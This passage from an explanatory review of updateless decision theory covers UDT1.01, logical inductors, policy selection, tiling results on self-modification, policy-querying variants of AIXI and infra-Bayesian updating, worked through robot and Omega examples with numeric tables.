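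Finding such points may be much easier in practice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for doing so on 61 problems, some of them about testing AI agents in simulation. Regret matching, which favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far, consistently beat the more common gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. It makes the search faster, but Alice and Bob could still end up on button 1.

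*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a stricter test that rules out some of the bad endings. The test also considers what happens if the agent changes its action everywhere it would receive the same input. If there is only one possible input, only the best policy passes. The driver who always exits fails because, in that version of the game, she would do better continuing at both intersections. But when no input can come up twice in a run, the stricter test is the same as the ordinary one, so it doesn't help Alice and Bob if they receive different inputs.

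### Tracking only the effect on expected utility

A locally affine environment also takes far fewer numbers to describe. A general environment needs a probability for every pair of a history and a policy, and the number of pairs is double exponential in n. A locally affine one needs only the influence of each row on each observation, which is about |A||O|²ⁿ numbers.

Diffractor gets a further reduction by not tracking where the influence goes. When the robot considers being slow with fragile parcels, it only needs to know that this raises its average earnings, not that the supplier is the reason, or even that there is a supplier. The owner could measure the effect by installing different versions of the software in different warehouses and comparing their earnings. Diffractor took the idea from an infra-Bayesian update rule, which condenses everything outside the agent's present situation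 into two numbers. The agent then needs one number for each action in each row, or about |A||O|ⁿ in total.

With two observations and two actions, each row needs only one number, because taking one action more often means taking the other less often.

| What the agent has to describe | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Any dependence on deterministic policies | about 9 × 10³¹⁰ | over 10³¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
| The influence of every row on every observation | 1,047,552 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
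| The effect of every row on expected utility | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The savings are limited because the estimated effects on expected utility hold only near the policy where the agent estimated them. If the robot is always fast, being slow with fragile parcels slightly more often gains 2.2 points per unit of probability. Once it is always slow with them, the figure is 1.0. An agent that uses hill climbing must therefore re-estimate these effects as its policy changes.

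With a camera, even the shortest of these lists is far too long to write down. Diffractor therefore wants an agent that can answer any question about how an action after some history would affect expected utility, working out each answer only when it needs it. Ordinary logical inductors can't do this. The programs that bet on one statement can use the price of any other, so the inductor has to calculate all the prices together.

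*UDT1.01* describes a way around this. Each statement has a room in an infinite hotel, with longer statements on higher floors. A program that bets on one floor can look only at prices from that floor and the ones below, on the same day or earlier. It also has to carry its money up from the lower floors, so it can't bet more than it has. The agent then needs to solve only finitely many problems of finite size to find any one price. Diffractor spent a long time trying to make the UDT1.01 algorithm behave sensibly with beliefs of this kind, but got lost in technical details and encourages other people to try.

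### Putting similar histories together

All these counts are still exponential in n, because every history has its own row. If the agent could sort the histories into polynomially many bins and give each bin a single row, the description would be polynomial too. Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to do this.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a similar technique called state abstraction. It groups histories that lead to the same rewards and the same future whatever the agent does next. In Dai's urn, it reduces the 671 possible histories before a draw to 35 bins, one for each count of red and white balls. *Markovian Policy*, a page of lecture notes, proves a general result of this sort for environments whose next state depends only on the current state and action. For any policy that uses the whole history, another policy that uses only the current state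 and the time produces each state and action with the same probability at every step. The second policy may need to randomise.

Grouping situations into bins can cause problems even without predictors. Poker programs simplify the game by treating similar situations as one, and Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this can make the player forget things it knew in the original game. Working backwards may then fail, as it does for the absent-minded driver. The agent can also try every policy only if there are very few bins. With two actions available in each bin, twenty bins allow about a million policies, and a hundred bins allow about 10³⁰.

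When predictors are involved, state abstraction can merge histories that the agent needs to keep separate. Suppose half of the fragile parcels have red labels and half have blue ones, and the supplier judges the robot only by what it would do with the red ones. The label doesn't affect what happens after the parcel arrives, so state abstraction puts both colours in one bin. The best policy for that bin is to be slow, which earns 3.4 points. A robot that is slow with red labels and fast with blue ones earns 3.8. To sort the histories correctly, the agent has to know which of them the supplier cares about, but tracking only expected utility was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

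## What can be planned in advance when thinking takes time?

UDT1.1 finishes its reasoning before the first observation arrives. The sorting robot has too much to work out beforehand, so it keeps calculating while readings come in. After a week it might work out that careful handling makes the supplier send more fragile parcels. This result should change its commands, just as a new camera image might, but the policy's table has no row for the result as it does for the image.

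### Observations without a row

Diffractor defines an observation as any data that the agent can receive and that affects its actions. An observation is plannable if the agent could decide beforehand how to react to it, by filling in a row of a table. It is unplanned if the agent couldn't do this or didn't. Camera images and touch readings are plannable, at least in principle. The robot also computes numbers to choose a policy, such as the chance that a parcel is fragile, the supplier's sensitivity to the robot's habits, and the robot's guess about what it usually does. These numbers are unplanned observations. The robot might act differently if any of them were different, but the finished table has rows only for sensor readings.

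In response to the possible objection that a good prior already contains all these numbers, Diffractor argues that a prior rich enough to capture complicated patterns, including patterns in the agent's own behaviour, takes a lot of computation to work out. The results of that computation are unplanned observations too.

The robot could try adding rows to its table for the results of its computations. With two possible readings and ten steps, the original table has 1,023 rows. If the robot also computes one estimate before each action, rounded to eight levels, and its table covers every combination of readings and estimates, the number of rows rises to about 586 billion. To fill them in well, the robot needs to know, for example, how slow handling after a high estimate affects its earnings in runs where the estimate came out low. It has to calculate these effects, and the results have no rows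 either, so each enlargement of the table creates more unplanned observations.

Diffractor uses two trees to describe the situation. In the contracted tree, every node is a history, as in the gripper's table. In the expanded tree, a path records both the readings and the agent's epistemic state at each step. An epistemic state contains expected utilities, guesses about the agent's own policy, and estimates of how an action in one place affects probabilities in another. One history in the contracted tree corresponds to a huge number of nodes in the expanded tree, because the same readings can occur with many epistemic states.

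An agent's later behaviour can therefore look random to its earlier self. If the robot plans to compare two grips whenever a dented parcel arrives and use the better one, it might now put the chance of a firm grip at 70 per cent, even though its program contains no randomness. The two trees also differ from the previous section's setting, where one fixed function described how the environment reacts to a policy. Here each epistemic state has its own estimates of what depends on what, and these can conflict, so two versions of the agent that have learned different things may work against each other.

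### When it pays to wait

Let x be the state of the world, y an action and f(x, y) the payoff. Then

max E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max f(x, y)],

where the maximum is over actions and the expectation is over states. On the left, the agent picks one action for every state. On the right, it picks an action after learning the state. As an illustration, suppose that a parcel is equally likely to be rigid or soft, and that the robot can use a firm or a gentle grip.

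| Parcel | Firm grip | Gentle grip |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 10 | 4 |
| Soft | 0 | 8 |

A firm grip averages 5 points and a gentle one averages 6, so a robot that has to choose immediately can expect 6. If it learns the type first, it gets 10 or 8, for an average of 9. It should wait unless waiting lowers its score by more than 3 points.

A robot using a table with one row for each type also earns 9 points. But if the robot needs half a second of image processing to recognise the type, a table of raw images is useful only if someone has already processed every image.

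The best table's value equals the right-hand side of the inequality only if the probabilities of the states don't depend on the table. If they do, as with the supplier, a table can do better than an agent that picks the best action afterwards.

According to Diffractor, a logical inductor (the betting system that improves its probabilities as it computes) will come to favour longer thought for the same reason, given some assumptions. The agent's future self will value the action it picks at least as highly as any particular action A. If the agent values A now no more highly than it expects to value A later, then deferring looks at least as good as choosing A now. Diffractor considers this condition the most dubious part of the argument.

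The condition fails when an early commitment has an effect that a later choice can't have. Suppose the supplier gives a 4-point bonus to any robot that has already committed to a gentle grip. The supplier can read a commitment in the robot's settings, but can't foresee what an uncommitted robot will do. Committing now is worth 6 + 4 = 10 points, while waiting is worth 9. When the robot reconsiders later, it will value a gentle grip at 6 on average, because the bonus is no longer available. The condition also fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable direction.

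Diffractor proposes a minimum standard for agents that can't plan for everything. In any plannable situation, the agent's way of thinking should do at least as well as a precommitted action that depends only on plannable information. In the example, a robot that always waits falls one point short of this standard.

### The UDT1.01 algorithm

Diffractor designed an algorithm, also called UDT1.01, to meet the standard. Observations and actions still come from finite sets, but the stream of observations no longer ends. At each history, the agent runs some algorithm on its current epistemic state. A metapolicy gives the probability of running each algorithm at every history. Diffractor then applied the hill climbing from the previous section to the metapolicy, asking which algorithm the agent should run slightly more often.

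UDT1.01 mostly does hill climbing on actions, using the agent's current beliefs. Apparently, for any metapolicy, history and rival algorithm, mixing in a little UDT1.01 does at least as well as mixing in a little of the rival. Diffractor calls the assumptions behind this result "concerningly strong" and has promised to discuss them later. Five of the ten planned posts in the *UDT1.01* series had appeared by December 2025, with the algorithm due in the eighth. No later posts seem to have appeared, so readers can't yet check the proof.

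The published posts do describe how the algorithm scores an action. *UDT1.01* distinguishes three kinds of effect an action can have, and the algorithm estimates each using the beliefs of a different version of the agent.

| Effect of the decision | Example | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: on the future | Slow handling holds up the next parcel | Its present beliefs |
| Retrocausal: on the agent's own past | A driver rescues a stranded hitchhiker only if he expects payment later | Those of the past self that expects the decision to affect it |
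| Acausal: on other branches of events | Omega pays after tails for what the agent would do after heads | Those of the latest self that didn't know how the coin would land |

Retrocausal effects work through prediction, so nothing travels back in time. In a problem called XOR Blackmail, a house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost the owner 10,000 dollars in damage. A predictor called Omega sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond by paying 100 dollars. An owner who would pay has the same chance of termites as one who would refuse, but receives the letter 99 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, and so loses 199 dollars on average instead of 100.

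In the supplier example, an always-fast robot gains 2.2 points per unit of probability by being slow with fragile parcels slightly more often. This gain is the sum of a causal effect and a retrocausal effect. The causal effect is −0.2, because a fragile parcel arrives one time in five and being slow then loses a point. The retrocausal effect is 0.6·4 = 2.4 and comes from the extra fragile parcels the supplier sends.

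UDT1.01 adds a fourth term, which Diffractor hadn't expected. It corrects for cases where the past self foresaw that the later self would choose badly because it would overlook the special power of early commitments. In the grip example, this term would represent the 4-point bonus.

For the causal, retrocausal and acausal effects, the agent defers to the most recent self that could still make a commitment and hadn't yet seen the effect of the decision. A later self would consider the outcome settled, as when a coin has already landed, while an earlier self would prefer to leave the commitment to a better-informed successor. The agent can't consult its future beliefs because it doesn't have them yet. It also shouldn't consult a self in another branch, because that self had no power to bind it and may not even have definite beliefs, for example if the digits of pi are different in that branch.

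The agent doesn't always have to follow its past self's wishes. Suppose the robot discovers that handling one fragile parcel slowly would lose 30 points instead of 1, because a courier is about to leave. Weighted by the same one-in-five chance, the causal effect becomes −6 and outweighs the 2.4 points from the supplier, so the robot should be fast. All the terms except the causal one depend on influence measures, so if the agent believes these are limited, causal effects will usually determine what it does.

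### Asking an old belief state a new question

To defer to its beliefs from last Tuesday, the robot needs to know what they imply about a situation it hadn't considered then. It therefore has to reason further from those beliefs whenever it needs an answer. But if it does so without a time limit, the "old" beliefs will contain everything the robot could work out today.

Diffractor tests this on counterlogical mugging, a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars because the trillionth digit of pi is even. Omega says that it didn't know the digit when it made its plan, and that it would have paid the agent 100 dollars if the digit had been odd and the agent was the sort to pay when it was even. Diffractor thinks the agent should pay, but might as well keep its money if Omega tries this with the third digit of pi, which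 is 4. Without a rule for separating these cases, the agent would do worse at such problems as it learned more digits.

The suggested rule lets the old belief state think for a time proportional to the length of the question. It gets roughly 12 units of time for the trillionth digit and 15 for the quadrillionth, far too little to compute either. But if Omega bets that an enormous number is odd, the agent can check the number's last digit, so it refuses to pay. It can also refuse if Omega names the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" for several months, since that leaves enough time to calculate the digit. The rule should also help a powerful agent cooperate with a simple one that trusts only quick, easily checked reasoning.

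A LessWrong commenter objected that the amount of computation is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether the agent trusts that Omega hadn't worked out the digit beforehand and would really have paid.

The hotel-like arrangement of statements from the previous section lets a logical inductor answer questions later, but Diffractor still couldn't use the result in UDT1.01. One obstacle is that the argument for switching to UDT1.01 requires a program to bet on the present estimate of utility after looking at the prices of longer statements about later estimates, which isn't possible under this arrangement. Diffractor hasn't resolved this.

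The estimates of influence can also be wrong. An inductor can reach an extreme price after very little money has changed hands, so a careless program can make the agent think that many of its future actions influence the present. The agent may then lock in bad decisions for a long time. Auctions might prevent this, though nobody has worked out the details. A program would have to put down a lot of money for every situation it marked as important, and would soon run out.

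The remaining difficulty is worst for a system that never stops, because the longer the robot runs, the longer the histories it must ask its past selves about. Diffractor recalls showing that an inductor can, in the long run, assign sensible prices on day n to statements of length up to c times n, for any constant c. To reach much further ahead, programs must tie up their money for so long that they can correct the prices only on rare days. Early beliefs about the very distant future will therefore be worthless. Diffractor concludes that estimated influence must shrink with distance fast enough for the agent to ignore its earliest selves and consult later ones.

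### Freezing a policy after a short period of thought

Alternatively, the agent could run a logical inductor for a while, use its estimates to choose a policy, and then freeze the policy. Abram Demski has studied this approach, called policy selection. A frozen policy can include instructions to calculate something later, such as the type of a parcel, so the robot can still gain the 9 points by waiting.

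Deciding when to freeze the policy is difficult. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025), so a policy that relies on them may be arbitrary. But if the inductor runs long enough to compute the trillionth digit of pi, the agent will freeze a policy of refusing to pay Omega.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two problems, the lack of updatelessness about computations and the agent's inability to observe the results of actions it doesn't take. In the post's version of the choice between 5 and 10 dollars, the utility is the number the agent outputs, yet an agent that relies on a logical inductor may not settle on 10. Wrong beliefs about the untaken action can persist because no outcome tests them. Freezing the policy doesn't solve this, since the inductor must still estimate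 the value of policies the agent has never tried.

Perhaps the agent could treat its early beliefs as binding only where this helps. To illustrate this, Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where every bias is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the official one. If the official toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars, and if it lands tails, Omega may pay the agent 100 dollars.

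In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing the practice tosses that actually occurred. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. After nine heads in nine tosses, the estimate is exactly 10/11, so the agent has no preference between paying and refusing. After ten heads in ten tosses, it should refuse.

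In the other version, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of paying across all the practice results it might have seen. Let q be the probability of a particular set of results. Being willing to pay after those results costs the agent at most 10q dollars on average and earns it 50q dollars on average, because the official toss lands tails half the time overall. The agent should therefore pay even after a long run of heads. UDT1.1 learns from the practice tosses only in the version where Omega takes them into account.

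Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its calculations the same way, but they find it unclear what should count as an observation. Thinking longer shifts the agent's whole set of beliefs, so they suggest that a policy should map complete belief states to actions. A statement describing tomorrow's complete belief state is much longer than any statement the inductor prices today.

Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification, Bayesian logical induction, which gives probabilities to these long statements too. It requires today's price for a claim to equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a claim has a price of 0.6 today, tomorrow's price might be 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. The change in price then counts as ordinary updating on an observation. But the requirement also permits an inductor that assigns probability one to the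 price staying at 0.6, and therefore probability zero to any change. Demski and colleagues take this to mean that the method needs further constraints.

### Updatelessness against learning

Even with unlimited computing power, a UDT agent can refuse to learn from experience. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives an example in which Omega asks for 100 dollars every week, always citing the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid 10,000 dollars for every week in which the agent would have given up the 100. Under the original prior, paying is as good a deal in week 100 as in week 1, so UDT pays forever. Many people who would pay the first time will begin to feel they are wasting money on a world that doesn't exist.

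The same work argues that a broad prior makes this much worse. For example, the agent might have ended up in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. In Dai's one-off mugging, a policy of paying gains 4,950 dollars on average. If the prior gives Lizard World and Earth equal chances, any reward above 4,950 dollars makes UDT refuse on Earth. If Lizard World has a prior probability of one in a thousand, a reward of about 5 million dollars is enough. Years of evidence that the agent lives on Earth make no difference, because UDT never discards Lizard World. An agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, even though such a prior includes many worlds like this.

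One remedy is to update on every fact eventually, with a delay. At time t, the agent follows UDT using a prior updated on everything it saw up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps advancing. For instance, the agent in week t might have updated only on the first t/2 weeks. If it learned about Omega's coin in week 10, it pays until week 20 and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent can keep paying, because it has never updated on the latest toss when it decides whether to pay.

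The drawback is that the agent's earlier self disagrees with its later self's refusals, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* answers that a UDT agent may have a reason to rewrite itself too, because an intelligent agent can see that its starting prior is poor. Its example is a group of designers who want to give an AI their own prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and drop the other. This is a good argument for updating on which prior to use, but it doesn't settle which other facts an agent should update on.

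Another suggestion is to treat the hypotheses in the prior as parties that bargain with each other, and to give less weight to worlds that demand too much, such as Lizard World. Nobody has worked this out in detail. The hypothesis under which the agent loses money in counterfactual mugging gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to agree to the payment unless the mugging is part of a larger bargain.

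Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless agents with logical inductors, sees a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. An agent that lets its actions depend more on what it learns later can respond better to others, but others can also exploit it more easily. For example, suppose two robots meet in a narrow aisle. Going ahead is worth 3 points if the other robot waits, waiting is worth 1, and a collision is worth −10. If a robot is 90 per cent sure that the other will notice its commitment and wait, committing to go ahead is worth 0.9·3 − 0.1·10 = 1.7 points, which is more than the 1 point for waiting. If both robots reason this way, they collide. A robot that always checks first whether the other has committed avoids the collision, but any robot that knows this can commit early and make it wait every time.

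Another LessWrong contributor replied that updatelessness never requires an agent to avoid information, because the agent can use what it learns in whatever way its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that updatelessness is exactly right for maximising expected value under a given prior. He worries that the prior has to determine how far the agent depends on later information, and that agents with different priors may make incompatible commitments before they can learn about each other.

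### When does a UDT agent keep its own decision rule?

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* notes that no known theorem showed that UDT agents avoid rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues set out to provide one. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. Their results are preliminary sketches.

In their formalism, a policy assigns one action to each observation, and memory counts as part of the observation, as in Dai's X. Each observation has its own set of available actions, and these sets do not overlap. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning that they force certain entries of the policy to take certain values. Each of these has a harmless version that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its own circuits. Self-modifications never fail, and a chain of them must end in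 a single definite policy. The formalism does not represent time explicitly.

UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. This follows from the single assumption that utility depends on what a policy ends up doing, because any policy that modifies itself can then be replaced by one that does the same things directly and is worth just as much. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 chooses everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision, while a realistic agent has to trust choices that it can't yet predict.

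UDT1 is closer to this, since it chooses one output at a time. But coordination problems like the two-copy game can give it a reason to rewrite itself as UDT1.1. In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure, because assuming that such problems never arise would amount to assuming that the agent trusts itself. An action that forces the agent's response to a later observation is worth as much as taking the harmless version and then giving the same response, which can't be worth more than the best pair of choices. So if the agent expects to do as well as the best pair by leaving the later choice to its usual rule, it gains nothing from the modification.

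The last step relies on the strong assumption that the agent knows, or overestimates, how good its later choice will be, even if it doesn't know what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

Their assumptions about observations and actions also fit poorly with a system that runs forever. A policy can be written out as an explicit table only if there are finitely many observations, but an endless stream produces infinitely many histories. In the third theorem, a self-modification can change only one entry and can't force another self-modification. But if the sorting robot installed a new controller, it would change its response to every later history. Demski and colleagues expect some limit of this kind to remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change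 in finite time.

In a follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, Ed, a PhD student in mathematics, tries to weaken the assumption that the agent knows the value of later choices. Ed first shows that if the agent's expectation falls short by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. Then, using a model of agents with limited computing power, Ed argues that the average error over many rounds tends to zero if the agent learns well enough. One version of the argument adds conditions on how choices in different situations relate to each other. Another has the agent try every combination of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely.

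These results, which seem not to have had outside review, concern averages. An average can tend to zero even if the agent is badly wrong in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one irreversible modification might destroy the decision rule. Trying every combination infinitely often also requires situations to recur, but a robot that remembers its whole history never receives the same input twice. The note still limits each modification to changing one entry.

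Demski's work has since moved away from updateless agents. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, he has made perfecting decision theory a lower priority so that he can study something closer to what happens in AI companies. He now models trust between agents that do update, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI.

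## Can the system update on new data and still follow the policy it would have chosen at the start?

An agent that updates keeps a description of its environment, revises that description after each reading and plans from the revised version, so it doesn't need a table with a row for every history. AIXI works this way, and its exchange with the environment can go on forever.

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, divides the exchange into cycles. In cycle k the agent outputs an action, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment responds with a percept, made up of an ordinary observation and a reward, and then the next cycle starts. If μ(q) is the probability of environment q, the value of a policy p over m cycles is

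V(p) = Σ μ(q) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ),

where the sum runs over the environments and the rewards are those that p earns in q. Hutter keeps m finite at first because the value might have no limit as m grows. An agent that knew μ would follow the policy with the highest value. AIXI doesn't know μ, so it uses a universal distribution, which covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

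In this setting, updating does no harm because the environment receives only the agent's actions. Hutter models the agent and environment as machines that share a tape for actions and a tape for percepts, while each has a work tape that the other can't read.

AIXI's environments can't represent Omega, because in any one of them the payment after tails doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after heads. So once AIXI is asked for 100 dollars, it refuses, like any other agent that updates on the result of the coin flip.

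A physical machine doesn't have a private work tape either. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that AIXI fails in the ways commonly alleged when it is part of the physical world. They focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

### Letting the environment query the policy

Diffractor tried to build an updateless version of AIXI by giving environments access to the policy. At any time, an environment can query the policy with any string of observations and receive an action sampled from the policy's probabilities. Omega is then easy to write as a program that, if the coin lands tails, queries the policy with "heads".

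The policy takes only strings of observations as input. If the agent can perceive its own actions, they count as observations too. This setup can also describe an agent that doesn't know what it just did, or one that sees what it did in a hypothetical situation.

Finding the best policy now means solving a common-payoff game with infinitely many players, one for each string of observations. The game can have bad equilibria, like the one where Alice and Bob both press button 1, and it can also be much harder to solve than that example. Omega might simulate the agent on a thousand different strings, treat each answer as the value of one variable in a logic puzzle, and pay according to how many of the puzzle's conditions the answers satisfy. To choose well, the agent has to solve the whole puzzle, even though each simulated copy supplies only one value.

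The construction also failed in a way that Diffractor hadn't expected. Suppose an environment queries the policy twice on the same input, and gives a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ. Always answering A gets a reward of 1, and so does always answering B. Mixing the two does worse, because each query draws a fresh action. An agent that answers A with probability p gets an expected reward of p² + (1 − p)², which is only 0.5 when p is one half. In ordinary game theory, a player can mix two equally good actions without lowering its expected reward.

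Diffractor's remedy is to draw a complete deterministic policy once and use it to answer every query. On this view, an agent may be unsure which action it will take, but it should expect to take the same action whenever it is in the same state. The absent-minded driver would do worse under this rule unless the environment gave her a fresh random string at each intersection, as UDT's world program does.

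A complete policy for endless streams contains infinite information, so the agent can't draw all of it in advance. The environment could instead record each answer when it first needs it, then reuse that answer. This would work if every environment eventually produced its next observation, but AIXI's environments are arbitrary programs, and some run forever without producing one. Diffractor's version avoids this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle supplies the next observation without running the program, so there is no record of which answers the program used.

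One can recover the record if its length on each turn stays below some computable limit. But a program might, with positive probability, make infinitely many queries in one turn and never finish. Diffractor knew of no way to keep the policy's later answers consistent with that turn.

Another idea was to build a new kind of oracle, which draws one complete set of yes-or-no answers and uses it everywhere. To prove that such an oracle exists, one could try Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires a compact space. Diffractor thought that the probability distributions over complete sets of answers don't form a compact space, but this seems to be a mistake. The complete sets of answers form a compact space by Tychonoff's theorem, and so do the distributions over them in the weak topology, which counts two distributions as close if they give nearly the same average to every continuous function.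 Compactness fails if only computable sets of answers are allowed. The theorem also has other conditions, so the oracle might still not exist. Diffractor didn't publish the algorithm because too many things were wrong with it.

### Judging a set of environments by its worst member

Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, later took a different approach, in which environments again respond only to actual actions. According to their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to an implementation of UDT. It starts from a more general problem than dealing with predictors. The real world is usually too complex to match any hypothesis an agent can work with.

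In Kosoy's example, an agent sees an endless stream of bits. It might suspect that every even-numbered bit is 0 but have no idea about the odd-numbered ones, which might not be computable. A Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the odd bits, and if no hypothesis in its prior is right about them, the usual theorems no longer guarantee that its predictions will improve. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are 0. Its prior assigns probabilities to such sets, whereas a Bayesian's prior assigns them to single distributions.

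Predictors are a special case, as Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. If something in the environment can predict the agent, the agent can't also have a perfect model of the predictor, because it could use the model to learn the prediction and do the opposite.

Let Ψ be a set of environments. Infra-Bayesianism scores a policy π by

min E[U | π, e],

where the minimum is over the environments e in Ψ. Each environment ignores what the agent would have done elsewhere, but the worst environment for one policy can differ from the worst for another. The score can therefore depend on the whole policy in a way that no single environment in the set allows.

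### An update that keeps the other branch

Taking the worst case makes it harder to update. Suppose the sorting robot has a warning light and its set contains two environments. The light comes on half the time in environment A and one time in a hundred in environment B. When it comes on, continuing to work is worth 10 points in A and nothing in B, and stopping is worth 2 in either. If the light stays off, the day is worth nothing in A and 10 points in B.

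Before the day starts, the plan to continue is worth 0.5·10 = 5 points in A and 0.99·10 = 9.9 in B, so its worst case is 5. The plan to stop is worth 1 in A and 9.92 in B, so its worst case is 1. The robot should therefore plan to continue. But if the light comes on and the robot updates each environment by Bayes' rule, continuing is worth 10 in A and 0 in B, while stopping is worth 2 in both. Stopping now has the better worst case, so the robot stops.

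Updating has removed two relevant facts. The light is much less likely in B than in A, and a robot in B gets most of its points on days when the light stays off. The infra-Bayesian update keeps both. After a history h, it replaces an environment e with

(P(h) · (e | h), P(not h) · E[U | not h]).

The first part is the environment after h, weighted by the probability λ that h happens. The second part is a number b, the contribution to expected utility from runs in which h doesn't happen. A policy's score after h is the smallest value of λ·E[U | h] + b over the set.

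| How the robot scores its options after the light comes on | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule in each environment | 0 | 2 |
| Weighting by λ only | 0 | 0.02 |
| Weighting by λ and adding b | 5 | 1 |

The last row matches the plan's score before the day started. Weighting by λ alone makes B look even worse, because it shrinks the points the robot can still earn there and ignores the 9.9 it would earn on other days.

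The full rule also rescales the result, with utilities between 0 and 1. Let E(f, g) be the worst-case expected utility if the agent gets f after h and g otherwise. The updated value of f is then

(E(f, g) − E(0, g)) / (E(1, g) − E(0, g)).

In the example, with all points divided by 10, this gives 1 for continuing and 0.2 for stopping. If the set has only one environment, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, because what happens outside h adds the same amount to every term and cancels. The update fails when nothing that happens after h can affect the worst case, because the denominator is then zero. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, so the newer contribution is mostly connecting it to reinforcement learning theory.

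To find λ and b, the agent has to know what its policy does in runs that avoid h, but not what it will do after h. The update therefore lets the agent stick to a good plan, but doesn't supply one. For example, in the button game, if the robot's policy for the other reading is to press 1, the best continuation for this reading is also to press 1.

McGregor and colleagues' rule for updating an environment doesn't need b. Their agents aim to succeed at least once, and may never find out whether they have. Suppose a parcel is on shelf 1 with probability 0.8 and on shelf 2 with probability 0.2, and the robot succeeds if it ever reaches onto the right shelf, but can't sense whether it has. After it reaches onto shelf 1, an observer with the same sensor data would still put the probability of shelf 1 at 0.8. Under the rule, the robot also assumes that it hasn't succeeded yet, so it concludes that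 the parcel is on shelf 2. Reaching there next raises its chance of success from 0.8 to 1. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering" because the agent's beliefs depend on its goal.

Under both rules, the probability of overall success is a fixed amount, from runs in which the next action no longer matters, plus a weight times the chance of success from here on. With a single environment, the agent can ignore the fixed amount and the weight because neither affects which action is best. With a set of environments, the agent needs both to find the worst case, because they vary between environments.

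Value-laden filtering can also fail when an agent has limited memory or limited randomness. McGregor and colleagues prove that it still works if the permitted policies have what they call the exchange property. They also show that it fails for the absent-minded driver, because no sequence of beliefs updated in this way can account for her best policy, which randomises.

### Turning a predictor into a set of environments

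In the infra-Bayesian treatment of counterfactual mugging, one environment has a hard-coded prediction that the agent will pay, and another has a hard-coded prediction that it will refuse. If the agent falsifies the prediction, it receives unlimited reward, which Kosoy and Diffractor call Nirvana. An agent that judges its options by their worst case never counts on this reward, so it acts as though the prediction will be right.

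Paying has a gain of −100, and Omega's reward has a gain of 10,000. When the request arrives, λ = 0.5 in each environment, and b is 0.5·10,000 = 5,000 in the first environment and 0 in the second.

| Prediction written into the environment | b | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | 5,000 | 0.5·(−100) + 5,000 = 4,950 | unlimited |
| The agent refuses | 0 | unlimited | 0 |
| Worst case | | 4,950 | 0 |

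The agent pays, and both scores are the same as before the coin toss. Without b, paying would score −50 and the agent would refuse.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* suspected that the trick was just evidential decision theory with zero probability on worlds where Omega is wrong. The reply was that this is true of Newcomb's problem, but that the two differ in counterfactual mugging, where an evidential agent that has seen how the coin landed doesn't pay.

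The encoding works only if the agent chooses among deterministic policies. If it paid with probability one half, it would have some chance of falsifying either prediction, so its expected reward would be unlimited in both environments. A robot that needs to randomise has to treat its coin toss as an observation, with a prediction of its action after each result.

The encoding also depends on the agent having a chance to prove a wrong prediction wrong.

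| Problem | Chance of exposing a wrong prediction |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 1/2 |
| XOR Blackmail, with a 1 per cent chance of termites | 0.99 if Omega wrongly predicts payment, 0.01 if it wrongly predicts refusal |
| Stranded hitchhiker | 0 if a driver who never errs by chance predicts refusal |

These chances are enough for the agent to choose correctly in XOR Blackmail. The worst case is −$100 for refusing and −$199 for paying, so the agent refuses.

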